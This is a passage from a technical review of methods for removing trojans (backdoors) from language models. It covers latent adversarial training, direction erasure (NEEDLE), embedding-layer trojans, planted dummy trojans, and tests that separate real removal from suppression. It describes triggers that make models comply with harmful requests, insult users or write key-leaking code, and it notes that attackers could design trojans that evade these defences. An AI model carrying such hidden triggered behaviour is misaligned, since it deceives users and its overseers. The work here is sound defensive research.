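Casper and colleagues divide the model at a chosen layer. The early part, $f_\theta$, turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and the late part, $g_\theta$, turns the activations into an answer. An imaginary attacker adds a small disturbance $\delta_i$ to the activations in between. With $y_i$ as the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ as the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that answer, the training solves

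$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner step finds the disturbance, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the prediction worst. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gives the correct answer anyway. The two steps alternate throughout training.

This method can remove a trojan only if the activations that the trigger produces are within reach of those that ordinary prompts produce. The search must also move toward the trigger's activations, but the objective doesn't specifically favor that direction. It favors whatever change harms the prediction most, which may have nothing to do with the trojan.

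Casper and colleagues tested LAT on Llama-2-7b-chat in 2024. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, and planted eight trojans in the desirable ones, using 25 examples for each. Each trojan linked a keyword to its own nonsense sentence, a pattern Hernandez later reused. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples in three ways: with LAT at the fourth of its 32 hidden layers, with adversarial perturbations to the token embeddings, and with random perturbations as a control.

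The whole experiment was run twice, with the same eight trojans but different data. With Anthropic's human preference data, LAT gave the better trade-off between forgetting the trojans and predicting desirable text. With BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled harmless or harmful, the embedding method did better. Either run alone would have given a clear ranking of the two methods, but the two rankings are opposite.

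Each dataset supplied both the clean data for the removal and the text among which the trojans were planted, so the change in either the removal or the injection may have caused the reversal. Separating the two effects would require planting the trojans with one dataset and removing them with the other.

Under some settings, all three kinds of training entrenched the trojans, meaning that the model predicted the nonsense sentences better than before. This happened even with random disturbances, so it doesn't require an adversary. Casper and colleagues measured the loss on the trojan sentences rather than ASR. A rising loss means that the payload has become less likely, but the model may still produce it.

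In tests on an image classifier, LAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training depended on the kind of trigger. LAT improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more when the trigger was a patch pasted onto the picture, but by 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the scene. LAT was also harder to configure, and its results depended on the choice of layer.

### Giving the search a target

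A defender who has some idea of the payload can tell the imaginary attacker what to look for. That is the change made by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. If $\tilde{y}_i$ is an example of the unwanted kind of answer, the attacker now picks

$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big),$$

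which is the disturbance that makes the unwanted answer most likely. The model then learns to give the wanted answer $y_i$ despite it. In practice they disturbed four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt.

They tried this on the five LLaMA-2 models from the trojan contest, which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Their baseline was DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, without any disturbance. The scores below come from the contest's reward model, and higher scores mean safer answers. The first three columns of scores are for prompts with the trigger.

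| Trigger | Before removal | DPO | DPO with targeted LAT | DPO with targeted LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and punctuation | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left every triggered score in the table below zero, and it made the trojan slightly stronger on the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". Adding targeted LAT helped a great deal on every model, and lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

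Removal was still incomplete after LAT. The model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" scored almost four points lower with the trigger than without it. That trojan had been the weakest of the four before removal but was the most resistant to it, so a trojan's initial strength is a poor guide to how hard it will be to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on prompts that contained a contest team's guesses at the triggers, which raised the scores in the third column by another 0.5 to 1.1 points.

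They suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, but this goes further than their evidence. All five trojans were injected through preference data and had the same payload, and the defender's examples of harmful answers were of the same kind as that payload. Removing a trojan that makes the model write insecure code in response to an ordinary request would require different examples, and a defender who has no idea what the payload is could not choose them.

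BEEAR is similar to targeted LAT. As *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes it, the defender chooses one layer and looks for a single disturbance to its activations that makes the model behave harmfully on every prompt. The defender then trains the model to behave safely with that disturbance in place, and also trains it on ordinary conversations to preserve its other abilities. Unlike LAT, which makes a new disturbance for each prompt, BEEAR relies on a trojan shifting the activations in much the same way for every prompt.

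The survey tested BEEAR on the models with the Shakespearean trigger. On the base version of Qwen3-4B, where training on refusals had failed, BEEAR cut the ASR from 52% to 0%. It also worked on the instruction-tuned version. Results on the Llama models were mixed, and in some cases the ASR rose. The trojan and its training data were the same throughout, so the shared shift that BEEAR depends on may form in some models but not others. The settings may also have suited Qwen better.

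### Smoothing the path between layers

CROW assumes that a trojan causes an abrupt turn in the activations. On an ordinary prompt, the activations should change direction only gradually from one layer to the next. The defender slightly disturbs the embeddings of clean prompts and fine-tunes the model to answer normally while keeping the direction steady. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell} \big(1 - \cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell-1})\big),$$

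where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, and $\alpha$ sets how much steadiness counts. The defender needs neither the trigger nor the payload.

Kim and colleagues found CROW far more effective on Gemma than on Qwen, although the injections were the same. The individual results suggest that CROW failed where it barely changed the model. It changed every Gemma model's answers to clean prompts by at least 0.15 nats per token, and no trojan kept an ASR above 24.5%. On Qwen, it changed the answers of the models with insult trojans by about 0.7 nats per token and mostly removed those trojans. It changed the answers of the other four Qwen models by less than 0.1 nats per token, and their ASR stayed at 87% or more.

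CROW may therefore have failed on Qwen more because of its strength setting than because of the idea behind it. A larger $\alpha$ might have removed more trojans from Qwen, though perhaps while damaging its general ability, as CROW did to Gemma. But moving the model further is not enough on its own. On Gemma's refusal trojan with the made-up word as trigger, clean SFT moved the model slightly further than CROW did but left the ASR at 100%, against 24.5% for CROW. The penalty on abrupt turns therefore seems to contribute something beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

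### Erasing one direction

NEEDLE involves no training. Kim and colleagues start with 100 plain prompts and add the trigger to a copy of each. At every layer, they average the activations over the model's answers, which gives a mean $\mu^t$ for triggered prompts and $\mu^o$ for plain ones. They take the difference $\mu^t - \mu^o$, remove the part along $\mu^o$, and scale the result to length 1. The resulting vector $b$ is their estimate of the direction in which the trojan moves the activations.

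Each layer adds to the model's running activations through two output matrices. The simplest edit replaces each matrix $W$ with $W - bb^\top W$, so the layer can no longer add anything along $b$. On Gemma's insult trojan, this reduced the ASR to 5.5%, but it also raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. The direction $b$ overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so erasing $b$ damages those directions too.

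NEEDLE avoids most of this damage by protecting four refusal directions, which Kim and colleagues estimate by comparing answers in which the model refused harmful requests with answers in which it complied. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $R$, the edit is

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. Since $b^\top u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, $b^\top W' = 0$, so the layer still writes nothing along $b$. Since $R^\top u = 0$, $R^\top W' = R^\top W$, so the layer's output along the refusal directions is unchanged. They apply the edit to layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting after each layer for the small drift caused by earlier edits. With these additions, the rise in harmful responses fell to 5.8 points.

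NEEDLE assumes that one direction per layer carries the trojan and that this direction is distinct from refusal. The code trojans fit this assumption very well, and NEEDLE reduced the ASR of all four to 0%. The refusal trojans fit it worst. Over the edited layers, their direction had an average overlap with the refusal directions of 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, where 1 means it lies entirely among them. The overlap was below 0.2 for the code trojans. After editing, the refusal trojans on Qwen still had ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%, the highest of any that NEEDLE edited.

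Kim and colleagues also had to estimate $b$ differently for the refusal trojans. Comparing refusals with normal answers would mostly have measured refusal itself, so they placed the same normal answer after both the triggered and the plain prompt. A defender who can set off the trojan would see that the payload is a refusal and could make the same adjustment, but the need for it means that the procedure depends on the payload.

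Whether removal works also depends on where the defender measures the activations. When the measurement used only the last token of the prompt, the simple edit cut the insult trojan's ASR to 9% on Qwen but left it at 100% on Gemma. Averaging over the whole answer worked on both models. The trojans had the same trigger, payload and training data, so an identical injection can leave the usable signal in different places in different models.

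Kim and colleagues translated each direction into the words closest to it and got "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult trojan, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code trojan. The direction seems to represent the payload at least as much as the trigger. All three payloads were fixed text, which may be why one direction was enough. A payload such as subtly insecure code, which differs in every answer, could well need more than one, but this preprint does not test that kind.

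Of the methods compared, only NEEDLE was tested on trojans injected by full fine-tuning. It reduced the ASR of an insult trojan from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, compared with final rates of 3% and 2% for the corresponding LoRA trojans. This is encouraging, because full fine-tuning could have spread the trojan over many directions. But the comparison is confounded by other differences in training. The fully fine-tuned models were trained on 2,500 examples, a fifth of them poisoned, and the LoRA models on 1,000, half of them poisoned. The learning rates also differed by a factor of twenty. Without results for clean SFT or CROW on the fully fine-tuned models, we also can't tell whether their trojans were hard to remove.

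### Trojans in the embedding layer

The embedding layer comes before every layer that NEEDLE edits. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tests EmbedX, an attack on the embedding layer. The attacker first trains the model to respond to an artificial embedding that belongs to no word, then adjusts the embeddings of several ordinary tokens so that any of them triggers the same response. On three models of one to four billion parameters, the attack success rate was 100% in all 18 set-ups, while accuracy on clean text stayed between 90% and 96%.

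According to the survey, the paper that introduced EmbedX had already reported that BEEAR offers virtually no defence against the attack. The removal failures on embedding-layer trojans mentioned at the start are consistent with this. Methods that change only the later layers leave the altered embeddings in place. Even full fine-tuning changes a token's embedding mainly when that token occurs in the training text, so training on clean data without the trigger will hardly change the trigger's embedding.

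A trojan of this kind also depends on the later layers, which have to turn the unusual signal from the embeddings into the payload, so a defence could in principle interrupt it there. NEEDLE might do this, because it needs only a consistent difference between triggered and plain activations, wherever that difference began. Nobody appears to have tried it on EmbedX. If several tokens act as triggers, the defender would also have to know at least one of them, and the others would have to move the activations in the same direction.

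### Which experiments changed the injection method?

A failed removal leaves the ASR high whatever the cause, but different causes need different remedies. OSFT did not remove the code trojans because its prompts gave the training nothing to correct, so better-chosen prompts would probably help. If a trojan lies in the embeddings and a method cannot change them, no choice of prompts would help. NEEDLE is less effective against refusal trojans because the direction it erases overlaps with those it protects. It could remove more of such a trojan by protecting less, but this would make the model somewhat less safe.

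The obstacle came from the injection method in the first two cases and from the payload in NEEDLE's case. Most of the experiments are poorly suited to separating these influences, because they varied the trigger, the payload or the base model but not the injection method.

| Experiment | What differed between the trojans | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| LAT on Llama-2 (Casper and colleagues) | Keyword, nonsense sentence, surrounding data | SFT, base model, number of poisoned examples |
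| Targeted LAT (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Trigger | Preference data, payload, base model |
| NEEDLE and its rivals (Kim and colleagues) | Trigger, payload, data mixture, base model | SFT with LoRA, except in the extra tests of NEEDLE |
| BEEAR on the Shakespearean trigger (*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*) | Base model | Trigger, payload, training data |

The success of targeted LAT is good evidence that it can remove trojans with different trigger strings, but it provides no evidence about trojans injected through SFT or pre-training.

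One other experiment in the survey did change the attack while keeping the model and the task the same. It tested Obliviate, a defence for people who fine-tune a pre-trained model that may already contain a trojan. Obliviate amplifies certain neurons and constrains the model's attention while the user trains a small set of added weights. The experiment used RoBERTa-base, an older model for classifying text, with trojans from two attacks on pre-trained models, POR and NeuBA. The added weights were either LoRA matrices or small extra layers. Without the defence, the ASR was at least 99.7% in every case. The table shows the ASR with the defence.

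| Attack | Task | ASR with extra layers | ASR with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | Film reviews | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| NeuBA | Film reviews | 14.2% | 79.1% |
| POR | News topics | 43.3% | 100.0% |
| NeuBA | News topics | 5.7% | 41.4% |

Obliviate worked better against POR than against NeuBA on film reviews, but better against NeuBA on news topics, whichever weights the user trained. With LoRA, a tester who tried only POR would have found a strong defence on film reviews and no effect on news topics. These models are classifiers, very different from current language models, and the table gives only one figure for each combination. But the reversal suggests that testing a second injection method on a single task may not be enough, because which attack is harder to remove can depend on the task.

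## Can planting known trojans help to remove unknown ones?

NEEDLE and OSFT need the trigger, and targeted LAT needs examples of the payload. A defender who has neither can still plant a trojan whose trigger and payload they know. Several groups have built removal methods on this idea. In the simplest form, the defender adds a known trojan to the suspect model, then trains the model to remove it, hoping that this also removes the unknown trojan.

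Planting known trojans should help to remove unknown ones if trojans share internal mechanisms, such as the same layers or the same direction in the activations. If they share these whatever their origin, a removal method tested on one kind of planted trojan should also work on other kinds. But researchers usually plant both the "known" and the "unknown" trojans themselves. If they inject both the same way, any shared mechanisms may come from the injection method rather than from something trojans have in common.

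### Overwriting the unknown trojan

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Locphylax, a defense that requires some clean training data but no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean examples mixed with examples that contain two triggers of the defender's choosing. The answer to both triggers is the same harmless sentence, "What can I say". An extra term in the loss pulls the two planted trojans together inside the model. Let $h_i$ be the final layer's activations on example $i$, let $n_k$ be the number of examples with trigger $k$, and let $\mu_k$ be their average activations. With $k'$ standing for the other trigger, the term is

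$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_{k'} \rVert^2 \right).$$

In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give ordinary answers to prompts with the two planted triggers.

Neither stage includes the attacker's trigger, yet after the first stage that trigger tends to produce "What can I say" instead of the attacker's payload. Lin and colleagues call this "answer overwriting". When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay close to prompts with the planted triggers in the final layer, but the pattern was much less regular in a middle layer.

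The main test of Locphylax used a trojan that puts "Aha" in front of the model's verdict on a film review. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after applying Locphylax.

| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short word | 90.2% → 0.6% | 88.4% → 7.5% | 98.0% → 8.3% |
| A phrase stating the year | 96.6% → 9.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| A long literary passage | 100% → 7.8% | 94.5% → 1.3% | 100% → 5.0% |

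The abstract reports an average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks", but that figure matches the average of this table alone, so it covers only one payload, injected by SFT, on one dataset. Within those limits the result is good. Plain SFT on clean data left average ASRs of 41% to 90%, depending on the model, so planting the extra trojans clearly helped.

Locphylax did worse when the trigger was a sentence structure. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR after removal was 23.07%. The trigger may not be the reason, because this test also used different data and a different payload from the main test. The payload here was complying with harmful requests.

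Lin and colleagues also tested trojans injected in other ways. They took two of the RLHF models from the trojan contest and planted another trojan with BadEdit, the weight-editing attack. They report attack success rates between 0% and 8.25% across the injection types.

To locate the trojans, they disabled individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on, by making each head attend evenly to everything. In the contest model with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", disabling a head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut the ASR by 97% on average. After the defender planted the new trojans, disabling a head in either layer cut it by only about 20%. Disabling a head in layer 7 cut it by 96%, compared with 19% before the new trojans were planted.

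Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the trojans share critical pathways. But the attacker's trojan depended mostly on other layers until the defender's training moved it, so the training seems to have created much of the sharing. Answer overwriting may not need the trojans to be similar beforehand. A model that learns to say "What can I say" whenever a prompt contains something odd would behave the same way.

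### A dummy trojan with the same payload

The claim that trojans are already alike is more central to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper, the defender doesn't know the trigger but knows what kind of payload to expect, such as compliance with harmful requests.

The defender picks a dummy trigger, the made-up word "BadMagic", and fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, each with a harmful answer. The same training includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't become unsafe in general. The defender then removes the planted trojan by training the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger. For a model that someone else has already trained, the procedure takes under nine minutes on one graphics processor. A developer can also mix the dummy examples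 into their own fine-tuning data as a precaution, then carry out the removal step.

Before testing removal, the group measured how similar pairs of trojans are inside a model. For each trigger, they took the average difference in activations between triggered and plain prompts at every layer, much as NEEDLE does. They then compared the differences for two triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both point the same way. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted words, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

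The removal results are strong. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the attacker's trojan was in place before the defence began. "Training on refusals" means training on harmful requests without a trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | Training on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
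| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| A sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR's 8.1% came with a collapse in the model's general usefulness, while the dummy trojan did no comparable damage. The dummy trojan method also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, and against a trojan that made models get mathematics problems wrong. With that trojan's trigger present, Llama answered 2% of the problems correctly before removal and 70.5% afterwards.

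However, the comparison lacks a useful control, which is to train the model to refuse harmful requests containing "BadMagic" without planting that trojan first. This training alone might have achieved part of the effect. In the Llama model that contained only the random-string trojan, "BadMagic" already produced compliance 33% of the time, compared with 5% for requests with no trigger. The attacker's trojan apparently responded somewhat to any strange word. A Bible-style trigger, which the group tried as an alternative dummy, produced compliance about 86% of the time in the same model before anyone had planted it. Some of that compliance may be unrelated to the trojan, since an archaic paraphrase can hide a request's meaning.

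The method mostly failed when the dummy trojan had a different payload from the attacker's. The dummy made the model call the user stupid, while the attacker's trojan made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced its own ASR to 2% or less in all three models. It also reduced the attacker's ASR from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, but made almost no difference on Mistral. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanism is specific to a task, so a defender who cannot guess the payload might have to plant several dummies.

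### Eight trojans in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked the question more systematically. They put eight trojans into the same model, removed one at a time, and measured what happened to the other seven. The trojans fall into four classes:

| Class | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Language switching | Continue in French; continue in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
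| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write in capitals; write in lower case |

Each trigger is a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The group used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. Gaperon is a family of open models whose developers planted language-switching trojans during pre-training. The group injected the other trojans by continued pre-training, that is, by training a finished base model further on general text. Examples of each of the eight trojans made up 1% of that text, and the injection took 50 updates.

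Removal consisted of 20 training updates on fresh text, 1% of which contained the chosen trigger followed by the document's normal continuation. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers did not change any trojan's attack success rate (ASR) in the eight-billion-parameter Llama, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain what happened to the other trojans.

In that model, removing the German trojan also suppressed the French one, which is perhaps unsurprising. Removing either letter-case trojan also suppressed the French one, and removing the language trojans suppressed the letter-case ones. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" trojan had almost no effect on the French one.

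The fixed-sentence trojans were the exception in every model. Removing trojans from other classes hardly affected them, and their average ASR stayed near 100%. Removing a fixed-sentence trojan, however, weakened some of the others. The group suggests that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does, but did not test this. A defender who planted only a language or letter-case trojan would have left both fixed-sentence trojans in place.

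To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changes inside the model. For every attention head and every MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), they measured how far a removal moves the activations on prompts that contain a given trigger. Write $\bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ for the average movement in component $\ell$ when they remove trojan $b'$, measured on prompts with the trigger of trojan $b$. Let $\bar d_{b}^{(\ell)}$ be the movement on the same prompts at the end of trojan $b$'s own removal. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

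$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar d_{b'}^{(\ell)} - \bar d_{b}^{(\ell)} \right|.$$

A small distance means that removing $b'$ disturbs the same components by about the same amounts as removing $b$ would. They calculated the distance throughout each removal run and compared it with the remaining ASR. The two rose and fell together, with a mean rank correlation of 0.93 on the larger Llama (1 would mean identical rankings). The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

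This fits the idea of shared machinery, but CASD records only how much each component moves, not in which direction, so two quite different changes could count as identical. Also, if removing one trojan happens to stop another from working, the activations on the second trojan's prompts have probably changed much as they would in its own removal. A low CASD may therefore partly result from the success it is meant to explain. A defender also cannot use CASD to predict success on an unknown trojan, because calculating it requires that trojan's trigger.

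The group acknowledges that the similar triggers are another possible explanation. Removal might just teach the model to ignore any three rare words in a row. This cannot be the full explanation, because the fixed-sentence trojans have triggers of the same form and survived. To test whether trigger similarity mattered, the group replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment trojan with ten owl emojis. Removing this trojan still had a noticeable effect on the French one, but removing the French trojan had little effect on the emoji one. The group attributes the weak result to a poor choice of pair, since these two trojans had not influenced each other strongly to begin with.

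### A shared signature in the weights

BD-VAX uses planted trojans to find weight changes that trojans have in common. Li and Kim (2026) compare the method to immunisation in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. The defender makes several variants of the suspect model, each with a different synthetic trojan, and records how planting each one changed the weights. Li and Kim call the changes that recur across the variants a shared backdoor signature. The defender suppresses the parts of the MLPs that carry this signature, then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. The method requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

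*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a closely related method, ProtoPurify, which builds a prototype trojan from pairs of clean and trojaned models. It then finds the layers of the suspect model that match the prototype and suppresses only the matching components. If the model has no trojan, few components match, so the procedure does little harm.

Li and Kim claim on their project page that BD-VAX defeats more than five types of attack. The only independent test, in which Kim and colleagues compared BD-VAX with NEEDLE, was less favourable. Across their six trojans, BD-VAX left a mean ASR of 37.6% on Gemma and 27.8% on Qwen. This was far better than clean SFT on the same trojans, but the standard deviation was about as large as the mean on both models, so BD-VAX removed some trojans well and others badly. On Qwen, neither BD-VAX nor any other rival to NEEDLE brought the ASR of one code trojan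 below 74%.

Research groups may tune their rivals' methods less carefully than their own, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if all trojans shared a signature and BD-VAX reliably found it, these trojans should have been easy cases because they have fixed payloads and short triggers.

### Does the sharing come from the injection method?

The objection raised at the start applies to most of these experiments. In the eight-trojan study, any of the eight can serve as the known trojan.

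| Experiment | How the unknown trojan entered | How the known trojan entered |
|---|---|---|
| Locphylax, main test | SFT | SFT |
| Locphylax, other injection types | RLHF or weight editing | SFT |
| Dummy trojan, main test | LoRA | LoRA |
| Dummy trojan, extra test | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
| Eight trojans, Qwen and Llama | Continued pre-training | The same training run |
| Eight trojans, Gaperon | Pre-training | Continued pre-training |

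Iwahana and colleagues always planted the dummy trojan with the same kind of fine-tuning as the original trojan, either LoRA or full fine-tuning. In the extra test, which used full fine-tuning on a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the dummy method cut the ASR from between 82% and 95% to between 2% and 6%. This shows that the method doesn't depend on LoRA, but they didn't test whether a LoRA dummy can remove a trojan planted by full fine-tuning. They also measured the similarity in activations only after training both trojans into the model together, in one run with the same settings.

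They did look into a different objection, that the activations are alike only because both trojans produce similar text. They found four prompts on which the two triggers led to clearly different answers, and the activation changes were still similar. They then used GCG, a method that searches for a string of characters that gets a model to comply without any change to its weights. On 16 prompts where both triggers and the GCG string led to nearly the same answer, the activation changes from the two trojans resembled each other more than either resembled those from the GCG string. These samples are small, but the results suggest that similar output is not the full explanation. The results don't answer the objection about injection methods. The two trojans came from the same training and the GCG string came from no training, so we would expect the same result if that objection were right.

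The failures are more informative because they show that a common injection method is not enough to make two trojans use the same internal mechanism. The dummy with the insulting payload had the same type of trigger as the trojan it failed to remove, and both entered through the same LoRA training. The fixed-sentence trojans survived the removal of other trojans injected into Llama in the same run. The payload therefore seems to matter a great deal. Only the experiments with mixed methods can address whether a common method is necessary.

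Of those, Locphylax covers the greatest variety, since it used SFT to remove trojans injected through RLHF and weight editing. But the shift between layers suggests that Locphylax overwrites the unknown trojan instead of relying on a mechanism the two trojans already share. Some of the rival defences also did reasonably well on particular injection types, so not all of these trojans were hard to remove. The result is better evidence that Locphylax works than that all trojans share a mechanism.

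The Gaperon models come closest to a direct test. Removing the lower-case trojan, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, reduced the ASR of the French and German trojans from pre-training, and removing those two weakened the lower-case one. Llama showed a similar link between language and letter case when all the trojans were injected together, so injecting them at different stages did not eliminate the link. However, both pre-training trojans switch the language, and nobody has tested a pre-training trojan with another payload in this way. The ASR of the language trojans also fell at a larger CASD than that of the trojans from continued pre-training, so the stage may affect how closely the two removals have to match.

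The obvious next experiment would keep the payload fixed and change only the injection route. A defender could plant a dummy with LoRA and test the method on trojans with the same payload injected through full fine-tuning, poisoned pre-training text and an edited embedding layer, none of which had been used to develop the method. Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. both point out that an attacker who knows about these defences could design a trojan whose effect on the activations is unlike that of any dummy a defender is likely to plant, but neither group tested such an attack.

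## How can a tester tell a removed trojan from a suppressed one?

Partway through Locphylax, the attacker's trigger tends to produce the defender's own sentence instead of the payload. A tester who measured attack success rate (ASR) at that point would get a low figure even though the trigger still takes over the model's answer, because ASR counts only responses that contain the planted payload.

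A model can therefore have a low ASR without having been repaired. It may still produce the payload in different words, its trojan may be dormant, or it may be too damaged to produce anything coherent.

### The same payload in other words

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated how trojans work inside fine-tuned language models. In 2026 an independent researcher repeated two of their removal experiments and scored the results differently.

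Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) inserted the trojan into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that a phrase stating the year made them reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that". One removal method switches off the attention heads that contribute most to this reply. The other sums those heads' average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting vector at one layer.

The replication broadly agreed with the original when scored by exact match. With 32 heads switched off, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) on new prompts was 65%, compared with 70% in the original paper. Qwen's was 74%, compared with 91%. Subtracting the vector worked better, cutting the ASR by 75% on Qwen and 95% on Llama.

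The researcher then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange (a proper answer with a few typos or something irrelevant added), wrong and refused. With 32 heads turned off, 58 of Llama's 256 answers contained a variation of "We are sorry", and exact match had counted them all as removals. Counting every refusal raised the ASR from 65% to about 99%, so the method had removed almost nothing.

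For the vector, the researcher compared the share of good answers on triggered prompts, $G_{\text{trig}}$, with the share expected without the trigger, $G_{\text{plain}}$:

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{trig}}}{G_{\text{plain}}}.$$

At its best layer, Llama gave good answers 30.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% normally, so the method restored 46% of the model's normal rate of good answers. On Qwen it restored 28%. The best layer also depended on the measure used. Judged by ASR, layer 20 was the best on Llama, but 69.5% of the answers there were the same sentence, "Sorry. I can not help with that". Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

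The result for switching off heads is solid because it hardly depends on the judge. Adding only the 58 near-copies to the exact matches already gives an ASR of 88%. The percentages for the vector are less reliable because they count a wrong or slightly odd answer the same as a refusal, which mixes what is left of the trojan with the damage done by removing it. The researcher checked the judge on 280 answers and put its accuracy at 95.4%, but settled disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning, and would not have noticed mistakes that the judge and researcher both made.

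This is also one person's work on one trojan in two models, so it shows that ASR can be badly misleading but not how often. Refusals may be an unusually bad case because a chat model can already refuse in many ways and can easily switch between them, whereas it has no such alternatives to a nonsense sentence. A looser scoring rule, such as the keyword list that Kim and colleagues used, would have matched "We are sorry" but can also overcount.

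A graded score such as edit similarity helps partly, because it can detect altered copies of the payload that an exact-match test misses. Averaged over all of Hernandez's filters, exact copies of the Alpha payload fell from 92% of completions to about 50%, but edit similarity fell only from 0.98 to 0.72. Unrelated text would score far lower, so much of the payload remained. However, edit similarity to a fixed sentence doesn't help if the model expresses the same insult in new words.

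Hernandez also saw a trigger produce another trojan's payload, nearly always Alpha's and usually word for word. A tester who checks each trigger's output only for that trigger's own payload would count this as a removal.

### Damage that looks like a cure

Switching off heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests. On Qwen, this began with two heads switched off, before the ASR had started to fall. Testing on plain prompts reveals this kind of damage if the prompts exercise the damaged ability.

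Testers can also check a removal method by applying it to a model that never had a trojan, where any change is a side effect. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, did this with a method that erases, from each part of a LoRA adapter, the main direction in which a trigger shifts its output. When they applied it to a clean adapter that had learned to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, because the method had erased much of the adapter's legitimate training.

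A general benchmark could easily have missed this. On 300 multiple-choice questions, a trojaned model repaired the same way scored 38.3%, compared with 38.7% for the original model without an adapter. The model had only half a billion parameters, and its low original score left little room for a drop.

### Bringing a dormant trojan back

If a trojan returns during training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the payload, the model cannot have learned it from that data. The trojan's return after pirate training in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is therefore strong evidence that it had only been suppressed. A trojan's failure to return is much weaker evidence of removal, because a different kind of retraining might still bring it back.

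A stronger test is to retrain the repaired model on data that includes a few poisoned examples. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They trained models repaired by several defences for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. Two of the strongest defences lost most of their effect, and the ASR recovered by about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had a trojan kept a low ASR after the same training, so the poisoned images alone were not enough to plant one.

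Min and colleagues found that a repair did last when they trained the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels, much as OSFT does with text. In one typical set-up, the average ASR was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the retraining.

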